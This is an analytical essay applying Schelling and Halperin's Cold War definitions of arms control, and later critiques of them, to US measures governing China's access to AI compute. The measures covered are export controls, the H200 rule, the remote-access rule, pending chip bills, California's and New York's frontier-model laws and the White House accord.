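# Cold War Definitions of Arms Control's Purposes Applied to AI Compute Policy

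## What Schelling and Halperin meant by arms control

Arms control is formal or tacit military cooperation between potential enemies in a shared interest. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the idea its classic form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a book about how the United States and the Soviet Union might live with nuclear weapons. They named three purposes: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. These purposes can also be used to assess US policies governing access, especially China's, to the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI).

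People in the field call that computing power compute. Developers need it twice, first to train an AI system and then to run it, and they get most of it from specialised chips that stand by the thousand in data centres. Governments treat compute as strategic partly because more of it has tended to yield more capable systems, and a capable system can help with intelligence work, cyber operations or weapons design as readily as with office work. The other reason is practical. Software and research ideas cross borders at almost no cost, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that only a few firms know how to make, so a state can count it, license it or hold it at the port. (Renting is harder to police, since a customer in one country can use chips that sit in another.)

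### From surprise attack to a general theory

Modern arms control theory grew out of one military worry, surprise attack. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, date its founding period from a 1958 conference where Western and Soviet-bloc experts discussed safeguards against such an attack. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Schelling pointed out that the subject did not belong under disarmament, where officials had filed it. A country that fears a surprise attack wants its retaliatory force to survive one, because an enemy who expects certain retaliation has little reason to strike. The aim was therefore to keep nuclear forces but make them harder to destroy, less prone to accident, and under less pressure to fire at the first alarm. Each side also stood to gain if the other side's force had the same qualities.

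Schelling's essay first appeared in *Arms Control*, the Fall 1960 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, guest-edited the issue. Its contributors ranged from the physicist Edward Teller to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. In the foreword, the engineer Jerome Wiesner recalled that discussion groups around Boston had spent two years on arms control with very little published work to read. He said this was because few people had studied the subject, not because of secrecy. Schelling and Halperin wrote their book from discussions at the Academy's Summer Study on Arms Control, with Brennan's assistance.

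In the introduction to their book, Schelling and Halperin called the recognition of a common interest the "essential feature" of arms control, together with "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in their military establishments. This wording appears in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, an essay by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In his own article *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Schelling wrote that states collaborate with potential enemies to reduce the likelihood of war, to limit war if it occurs, or to reduce "the costs and risks of preparation for war". The "or" means that a measure can qualify by serving only one of these purposes.

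Brennan had offered a looser definition the year before. He thought of arms control as "a cooperative or multilateral approach to armament policy" that should improve the security of each nation taking part. Armament policy, for him, covered the number, development, deployment and use of weapons in calm periods, crises and war. He added the rule of thumb that a measure is worth having if it removes more danger than it introduces. An inspection system, for example, might expose secret rearmament but also help an attacker find targets.

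Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations working in Britain, described arms control in 1961 as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field". The cooperation could rest on interests peculiar to the two states or on interests that others shared, so Bull's version leaves room for the safety of bystanders. His purposes, as Larsen and Wirtz set them out, only partly match the American list. He too wanted to halt the drift to war and to free the resources that armaments consume, but his remaining purpose was moral: preparing for war is wrong in itself. (Later writers have cut the list in other ways; Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) has disarmament, stability and advantage.)

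These definitions are broad enough to cover compute, even though chips are not weapons and most never reach a military. Brennan counted a halt to the production of fissionable material as arms control, and that would limit an ingredient of weapons rather than the weapons themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) already applies Schelling's premise to military AI. The premise is that war is not zero-sum, so adversaries can find outcomes that leave both better off.

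### Jervis's two postulates

Writing in the Gorbachev years, Jervis identified two postulates underlying this work. The one he called fundamental was that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy itself. Nearly everyone in 1960 already knew that Washington and Moscow could agree on something, and even hardened cold warriors would bargain on some subjects. The arms controllers' claim was surprising because it placed the common interest where common sense expected the sharpest conflict. Although only one side can win a war, both can lose it, in the sense that both would have preferred some other outcome to fighting.

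Schelling had identified specific interests that the rivals shared. Both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage, even an advantage that either side could use. Both wanted to avoid being drawn into war by a false alarm, a loss of control, or a third country. They might also save some money by jointly giving up efforts that cancelled each other out. None of this required trust. Schelling thought the rivals would probably reason more clearly if they admitted to thorough distrust, and he recalled that ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass.

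The other postulate is that arms control is part of security policy. Schelling and Halperin wrote that the aims of arms control and of national military strategy should be "substantially the same". This was nearly as odd to readers of the 1950s as the claim about the Soviet Union, because they were used to thinking of disarmers and generals as opposing camps. Jervis shows that the two claims depend on each other. If every American military gain were a Soviet loss, a sound American military policy would have nothing to offer Moscow, and arms control could only weaken that policy. The claims became plausible once strategists accepted that the main purpose of nuclear forces was to prevent war, since a force built for that purpose can be better for its owner when the enemy also feels secure.

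But Jervis argued that when one state is highly aggressive, the rivals still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, but much good military policy will no longer be good arms control. How far the postulates apply to a given rivalry therefore depends on what one believes about the causes of war.

### Arms control and disarmament

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Arms control, in Bull's usage, means restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments policy, including the character, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number. Sometimes a cut makes both rivals safer, and it is then both disarmament and arms control. Schelling objected to assuming that this is the normal case. People spoke of levels of armament as if they could only go up or down, when rivals might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or new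 arrangements in addition to their existing arms.

Suppose that both sides move their nuclear weapons from fixed sites, which an accurate first strike could destroy, to submarines that an attacker cannot find. The number of weapons may stay the same or rise, and the cost may well go up. But neither side now needs to fire early for fear of losing its weapons, so a false alarm is less dangerous. An advocate of disarmament sees no progress, or sees a defeat. An advocate of arms control may see a success, though Schelling added that this depends on whether the submarines are better at surviving and retaliating or at getting close enough to strike without warning.

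He also doubted that low numbers of weapons are safe in themselves. When both sides have few weapons, a little cheating gives a large advantage, and a new arms race could start from there, more violently than before. Such views angered many supporters of disarmament, who, according to Larsen and Wirtz, regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. The terms were also disputed. Specialists had adopted "arms control" because they found "disarmament" vague and utopian, as the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament* recounts, while the United Nations went on using "disarmament" for measures of every size.

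The newer idea is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a stockpile has shrunk, but deciding whether a change makes a crisis safer takes strategic analysis, and Schelling conceded that experts would disagree and that their answers would go out of date. His example was the reconnaissance satellite, which might be welcomed one year for giving warning of an attack and feared the next for helping an attacker aim. The problem is worse for compute, because the same chip can run a hospital's software and a targeting program on the same day.

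### Tacit and unilateral steps

Robert Bowie, a Harvard scholar writing in *Daedalus*, defined arms control as any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential. Brennan wrote that cooperation could also be tacit, partial or grudging, though he admitted that many of his colleagues preferred to keep the term for explicit agreements.

The best Cold War example was happening as Schelling and Halperin wrote. The nuclear powers observed a moratorium on weapons tests from 1958 to 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary*. Schelling noted in 1960 that they had signed nothing and specified no terms, and that the United States had no right to inspect, so neither side could be sure the other was complying. He thought the moratorium probably held because each side believed the other would resume testing if it did. He thought the same expectation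 was the main sanction behind a signed treaty, so he called the moratorium a genuine, though tentative and temporary, instance of arms control. Public opinion had also pushed toward a halt in testing, and formal talks on a test ban were under way, so this is not a pure case of restraint based on that expectation.

By the same reasoning, a unilateral step can count as arms control. A government may hold back from something, or propose a limit by observing it, and let its rival understand that the restraint will last only as long as the rival does something comparable. This condition separates such a step from ordinary prudence, as when a state stops building a weapon because it does not work and asks for nothing in return.

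The offer can succeed only if the rival understands it. Schelling thought tacit limits had to be simple and conspicuous, preferably all-or-nothing. Without negotiating, two governments could both settle on no nuclear tests at all, but they could hardly settle on the same permitted yields and altitudes. The rival must also be able to see the purpose. If Washington sharply raised its defence budget to pay for missiles that were slower to react and harder to destroy, it might be making the world safer for Moscow, but Soviet planners who saw only the larger budget could conclude the opposite and prepare to strike sooner.

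He also observed that the tacit understandings of his day mostly covered what the two sides did with their weapons, such as the lines that patrolling bombers did not cross, and seldom what they owned. This is a discouraging precedent for limiting stocks of AI chips by example alone. CNA's reading of Cold War cases is also discouraging. In its view, cooperation between great powers to reduce nuclear risk is more likely to emerge and last when policymakers take a long view, cheating is hard to hide, and neither side thinks that relative gains matter.

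### The three purposes, and whose losses they count

In modern notation, let p be the chance of war between two rivals, D the damage one of them would suffer, and C that state's cost of being prepared. Its expected loss is p × D + C. Each purpose in the 1961 book is to reduce one of these three quantities. Both rivals have the same p, because a war would involve them both, but each has its own D and C. A change that lowers the expected loss of both is mutual risk reduction. The formula is only a guide, because political costs have no natural unit and nobody knows p.

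Reducing the likelihood of war means lowering p below what it would have been without the measure. The founders worried most about a war that neither side wanted, set off by a false alarm or the fear of being struck first. To lower that risk, a government has to consider how its precautions look to its adversary. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts that the futurist Herman Kahn believed the United States could minimize nuclear risk by choosing its own offensive and defensive forces well. Some of his fellow strategists answered that a superpower's sensible self-protection could push its adversary into an arms race or make a crisis worse. In their view, even a government that cares only about its own citizens has to take into account how safe its adversary feels.

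Limiting scope and violence means lowering D once war has begun. Scope is how far the fighting spreads, including which countries and weapons it draws in, and violence is the destruction it causes. Schelling included ending a war under this purpose, since both sides may need a way to prove they have stopped. He meant damage to both sides. In a war that began by mistake, he argued, living Russians and unspent American weapons would be Washington's main bargaining assets, so sparing Soviet cities served an American interest. A measure that protects one population by leaving the other more exposed may be sound defence, but it does not meet this standard of common interest.

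Lowering the costs of preparation means lowering C for both sides. The clearest savings come from cutting programmes that offset each other. Information can also help. In a hypothetical case from Schelling, each side feels safe as long as the enemy has less than twice as many missiles. Two governments that know each other's numbers can both stop at a modest level, while two that are guessing may see no safe place to stop. Yet the founders promised less about saving money than about any other purpose. Brennan listed economic savings as a reasonable goal but warned that arms control would very likely cost more than existing policy, because inspection is expensive and the cuts might be slight.

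The word "political" in the 1961 formulation extends this purpose beyond budgets. It can sensibly be read to include the suspicion that visible preparation causes in a rival, friction with allies who must share the burden, and secrecy and emergency powers at home. Schelling's phrase "costs and risks" and Michael Krepon's 2018 summary for the Stimson Center, which refers to the costs and risks of the arms competition, also cover more than money. A compute measure could therefore save the Treasury a great deal and still fail to serve this purpose if it left the two governments more hostile or their trading partners more resentful.

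The two sides need not gain equally. Schelling expected most single measures to favour one side somewhat, but thought these biases could offset one another in a larger package. Strategists also disagreed about which purpose mattered most. Most have put preventing war first, but Krepon recalls a 1976 dissent by Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of nuclear strategy. Brodie thought war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely, and doubted that arms control could change the odds much. He believed that only very small arsenals would limit the destruction if war came. That left saving money as the remaining purpose. His favourite example was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which in his view had saved taxpayers from paying for an expensive system that did not work well.

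## US measures on AI compute and the aims they state

The United States regulates AI compute through several measures rather than a single law. Federal export controls are the main one. California and New York also impose duties tied to very large training runs, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. More measures may follow soon, because Congress was close to passing several bills on chips in early December 2026.

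The federal rules are denial measures because they limit the chips, chipmaking tools or rented compute that a rival can obtain. The state laws and the accord concern how developers behave, regardless of where their chips are.

### The export statute and the doctrine of the lead

The denial measures are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the executive branch licenses exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act directs the government to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security. It also limits controls to what is necessary and requires full consideration of their effect on the American economy first.

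Congress gave the statute purposes beyond keeping useful goods from hostile armies. One is to "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States", and a further clause ties national security to US leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. Another purpose is to control goods that would help a country acquire "destabilizing numbers or types of conventional weapons", which is the act's closest match to the language of Schelling and Halperin.

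Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the aim of leadership most strongly in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". American controls could loosen under the older policy as China advanced, provided the gap stayed the same, whereas Sullivan's policy treats no gap as large enough. A lead that a government values for the gap itself is a relative advantage, although Sullivan confusingly used the word "relative" for the older policy.

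He described the controls differently in April 2023, when he said at the Brookings Institution that they would stay narrowly focused on "technology that could tilt the military balance". The two statements are compatible if any large lead in chips eventually matters militarily. But they could lead to different rules, since the narrower aim would not cover a chip used only to run a shopping site.

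The Trump administration kept the emphasis on winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, and it calls denying advanced compute to adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan also recommends that the government explore ways to verify where exported chips are, and Congress has since taken up the idea.

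### Controls on chips, memory and chipmaking tools

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the controls. It describes an item in technical terms, names the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence, and announces how it will judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, it will refuse an application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption.

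A controlled chip remains subject to licensing after export, so a firm that re-exports it, or transfers it to a new owner in the same foreign country, may need its own licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, the bureau also claims authority over many items that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or tools. Without that rule the controls would miss most of the market, because the factories that make the most advanced AI chips are largely in Taiwan.

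The present system of export controls began on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the original rule covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, chipmaking items, and certain uses in supercomputers and chip factories. It identified restricted AI chips partly by their processing power and partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau dropped connection speed from the test and restricted those versions too.

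In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside an AI processor to reduce the time it spends waiting for data. Without this memory, a country that can make processors will still find it hard to build competitive AI chips. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) combined changes for chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists the memory controls and two new foreign direct product rules among the main additions. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records that on the same day the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register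 of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods.

A Chinese company could still design an AI chip, describe it as something else and order it from a foreign manufacturer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring manufacturers and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because the bureau has approved the designer. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers with headquarters in Israel, a close US partner, can no longer qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already hold approved status.

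When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2022 rule, it said that China was using the kinds of items the rule covered to build advanced weapons, to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making", and to abuse human rights. In a later statement on the 2022 and 2023 rules, the bureau said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

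Lawyers who advise exporters describe a wider purpose. Squire Patton Boggs wrote that the 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole series of rules since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes. The wider description fits the rules better, because they control chips based on how powerful they are, without requiring proof that the buyer serves the military.

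In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for licensing advanced chips and added controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of certain AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

### The H200 rule

The main exception to the chip controls is for the H200, a powerful but ageing Nvidia data-centre chip from the Hopper generation. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places it two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin family, with Blackwell in between.

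Until January 2026 the bureau's default was to refuse licences to sell such chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could supply approved Chinese customers. The bureau's rule, which the Federal Register published on 15 January 2026, moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a licence, which the bureau could refuse, and refusal remained the default for more advanced chips.

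The exporter has to meet several conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out:

- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for use at home;
- the exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer must follow export compliance procedures, including screening;
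- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.

The testing condition requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China, and eligible H200s face a 25% tariff when they enter. The volume cap is a proportion of American purchases, so China may buy more if American customers buy more. The cap limits only these sales to China, whereas some proposals would set a target for the ratio between the two countries' total compute.

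Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, defended the change in January, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" and that export controls should evolve with technology while protecting national security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. The rule and the controls it relaxes share the goal of keeping American leadership, but Sullivan pursued it by withholding chips, while Kessler's approach was to sell older ones so that the revenue and customers stayed with American firms.

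The sales that followed were far smaller than the approvals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, citing licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released in November. Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of these chips as of May. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible, even though more buyers held approvals.

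Trade picked up for a while. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, without disclosing how much came from the H200. But Beijing was restricting imports to encourage its companies to use domestic processors, and Financial Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The rule is still in force, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

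### Renting chips in other countries

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still rent computing time on them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold only computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve customers in China.

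The Trump administration moved against this practice in mid-November 2026 with an interim rule that took effect on the 19th. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent sits in one of those places count too. (The embargo group also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.)

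The bureau defines "large" by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips that serve such customers. TechCrunch estimated that this equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by splitting the work between buildings. Smaller rentals need no licence under this provision, and the bureau exempted commercial recommender systems like those that online shops and social media companies use.

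The rule still applies after the first sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an overseas data centre operator that buys chips for local customers needs authorisation if it later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

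The bureau imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It did so because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would end up with Chinese buyers, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates under a similar requirement, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

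The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. (The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".) Oddly, the announcement also states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's supporters in Congress were more direct about the rivalry with China. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race".

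The bureau's legal power to do this is uncertain. It had long advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, presumably because it thought it needed the authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises both points. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited large rentals all along, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers call this claim contestable. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so the limit and the method of adding up linked centres could still change.

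### Location checks and the bills before Congress

Controls on rented compute do little about chips that have already been smuggled. The Chip Security Act would require checks meant to reveal such smuggling, but it was not yet law in early December 2026.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them.

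The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. That text gives the department up to one year after enactment to impose the requirement, and defines the purpose as "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count, so the act would not necessarily put a tracker in every chip.

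One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server at a known place and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip registered in Texas has not moved to Shenzhen, though it cannot give the chip's address. Chip companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to adopt Nvidia software that can report the location of processors for government audits.

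Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, worries that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move illegal chips before the audit. The committee's text calls for "periodic" visits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. This is a fair objection to one way of carrying out the act, but the Commerce Department could still choose stricter methods when it writes the detailed rules.

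The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and would give Congress more oversight of exports. Eastland says the ban would last 18 months or more, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent. The White House helped add provisions to the bill against remote access from China. Its sponsors, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, want it to cut off the "various pathways" by which China gets advanced chips.

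The Match Act covers the tools that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies to tighten the allies' export rules, and the administration would then have to impose its own controls on foreign toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron have the most at stake. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned foreign engineers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest version would allow it with American permission. Pete Ricketts, the bill's Republican sponsor, defends it on national security grounds.

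### Compute thresholds in California and New York

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a duty or limit applies. The remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP refers to the size of a cluster. California and New York instead count the total operations a developer uses to train a model, and both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models before releasing them. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns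 about catastrophic danger. Legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems among the dangers in the act's findings.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul presented it as a way to protect the public while the federal government failed to act.

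Neither state limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model, but developers that train above a threshold must meet certain duties. The threshold is a way to find the companies whose models might be dangerous without testing every model, and it leaves small developers alone.

The state threshold is also far above what a cluster at the federal rental limit could reach in a normal training run. With 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP amounts to 750,000 trillion operations a second. At that speed, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 133 million seconds, or a little over four years without interruption. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their maximum speed, although using 8-bit operations would halve the time. The federal government is therefore restricting Chinese access to clusters much smaller than the ones American companies use for the models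 that California regulates.

Congress may still override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal AI bill so that it would override only those less strict than its own provisions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary, and none limits how much compute a company may own or use. The accord counts as a compute measure only because these companies design or operate a large share of the world's AI chips.

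Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside evaluator check that these controls work, and a board committee receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the signatories have not agreed on a single testing method.

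The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's stated aim that companies should "ensure that their technology behaves as intended" and fix problems promptly. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They made no commitments to or about China, with which the United States had agreed on an incident channel and a dialogue on AI a few days earlier.

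### Measures and stated aims

The aims below are those that the legal text, its sponsors or the responsible officials give.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | What it limits or requires | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips, memory and chipmaking tools | In force since October 2022, with later additions | Exporters, and foreign firms that handle items under US jurisdiction | Licences for advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and tools bound for China | Deny China chips "critical for military advantage"; in Sullivan's doctrine, keep the largest possible lead |
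| H200 rule | In force since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping under it | Exporters of the H200 and similar chips, and their Chinese buyers | Case-by-case licences, with sales capped at half the US quantity | Strengthen the American technology ecosystem while protecting national security |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026, as an interim rule | Chip suppliers and data centre operators worldwide | Licences for supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese and other listed companies; licences for chips sent to certain third countries | Stop companies from avoiding chip controls through third countries; for Moolenaar, protect America's lead |
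| Chip Security Act | Bill | Companies that export or transfer advanced chips | Location or inventory checks on chips abroad | Detect illegal diversion |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bill | Chip sellers and providers of remote access | A ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, and limits on remote access | Cut off China's routes to advanced chips |
| Match Act | Bill | Allied and US makers of chipmaking tools | Tighter limits on selling and servicing tools in China | Protect national security |
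| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for the largest companies | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports | Reduce catastrophic risks through transparency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Safety plans and incident reports | Protect the public from serious harm |
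| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Six US companies | Internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Ensure that AI technology behaves as intended |

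## Whether denying chips to a rival is arms control

Most of the federal measures limit what China can obtain and ask Beijing for nothing in return. That makes it doubtful whether they are arms control at all, since Schelling and Halperin defined the term as cooperation between potential enemies. The case against runs as follows:

1. Arms control requires an interest that both rivals share, and some reciprocation between them.
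2. A government that denies chips to its rival wants a gap, and does not offer to lift the denial in exchange for restraint.
3. Denial is therefore competition by other means.

The conclusion holds if the premises are true. But some writers define arms control more broadly, others consider seeking a gap in capability a legitimate form of it, and the United States has sometimes been willing to trade away its chip controls.

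### Shared interest and reciprocation

Larsen and Wirtz write that all plans for arms control presuppose "some form of cooperation or joint action" on military programmes. They accept unilateral steps and implicit cooperation, so the lack of a chip treaty with China does not rule out counting chip denial as arms control. They also mention a broader definition, which chip denial easily fits. It includes nonproliferation, which means keeping weapons from spreading, and counterproliferation, which can include military action against a state that acquires them.

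The broader definition also covers many other policies. The same book suggests that George W. Bush's administration practised a form of "neo–arms control" through preemption and preventive war, because its goals were basically the traditional ones. A term that covers both an agreement with an enemy and an attack on one does little to help sort policies. Part of nonproliferation fits even the narrower definition, because the states that join a nonproliferation treaty accept its limits themselves.

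The narrower definition can be turned into a two-part test. First, the measure must serve a shared interest by advancing at least one of the three purposes for both rivals. Second, whether it continues must depend, at least tacitly, on some military restraint by the other side, which must be able to recognise the offer.

Either condition alone would make the definition of arms control too broad. An ultimatum depends on what the rival does, but it may serve only the state that issues it. Better locks on nuclear warheads make both sides safer, but a sensible government would keep them whatever its rival did.

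The chip controls now in force do badly on both counts. None of the federal rules specifies a military concession China could make to get the rule lifted. Both countries may be safer if armies adopt AI more slowly, but that shared interest is a reason to slow both armies, and the controls are meant to slow only China's.

### Maurer's three purposes

The historian John Maurer gives the best reason to resist this verdict. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he discusses Jervis's remark that any theory of arms control meant to prevent war must rest on a theory of what causes war. Scholars have never agreed on the causes, and Maurer derives a different purpose for arms control from each of three explanations of war.

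Some scholars blame war on the groups that promote it, above all the arms industry and its allies in government. They argue that these groups lobby for confrontation and make violence seem normal to leaders. On this view, the purpose of arms control is disarmament, and cutting weapons matters mainly because it weakens the organisations and attitudes behind them. Disarmers think in the long term and will accept small steps. Many praise the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although it bound only two countries and covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Critics reply that arms industries may result from political quarrels, and that disarming could remove the forces that deter an attack.

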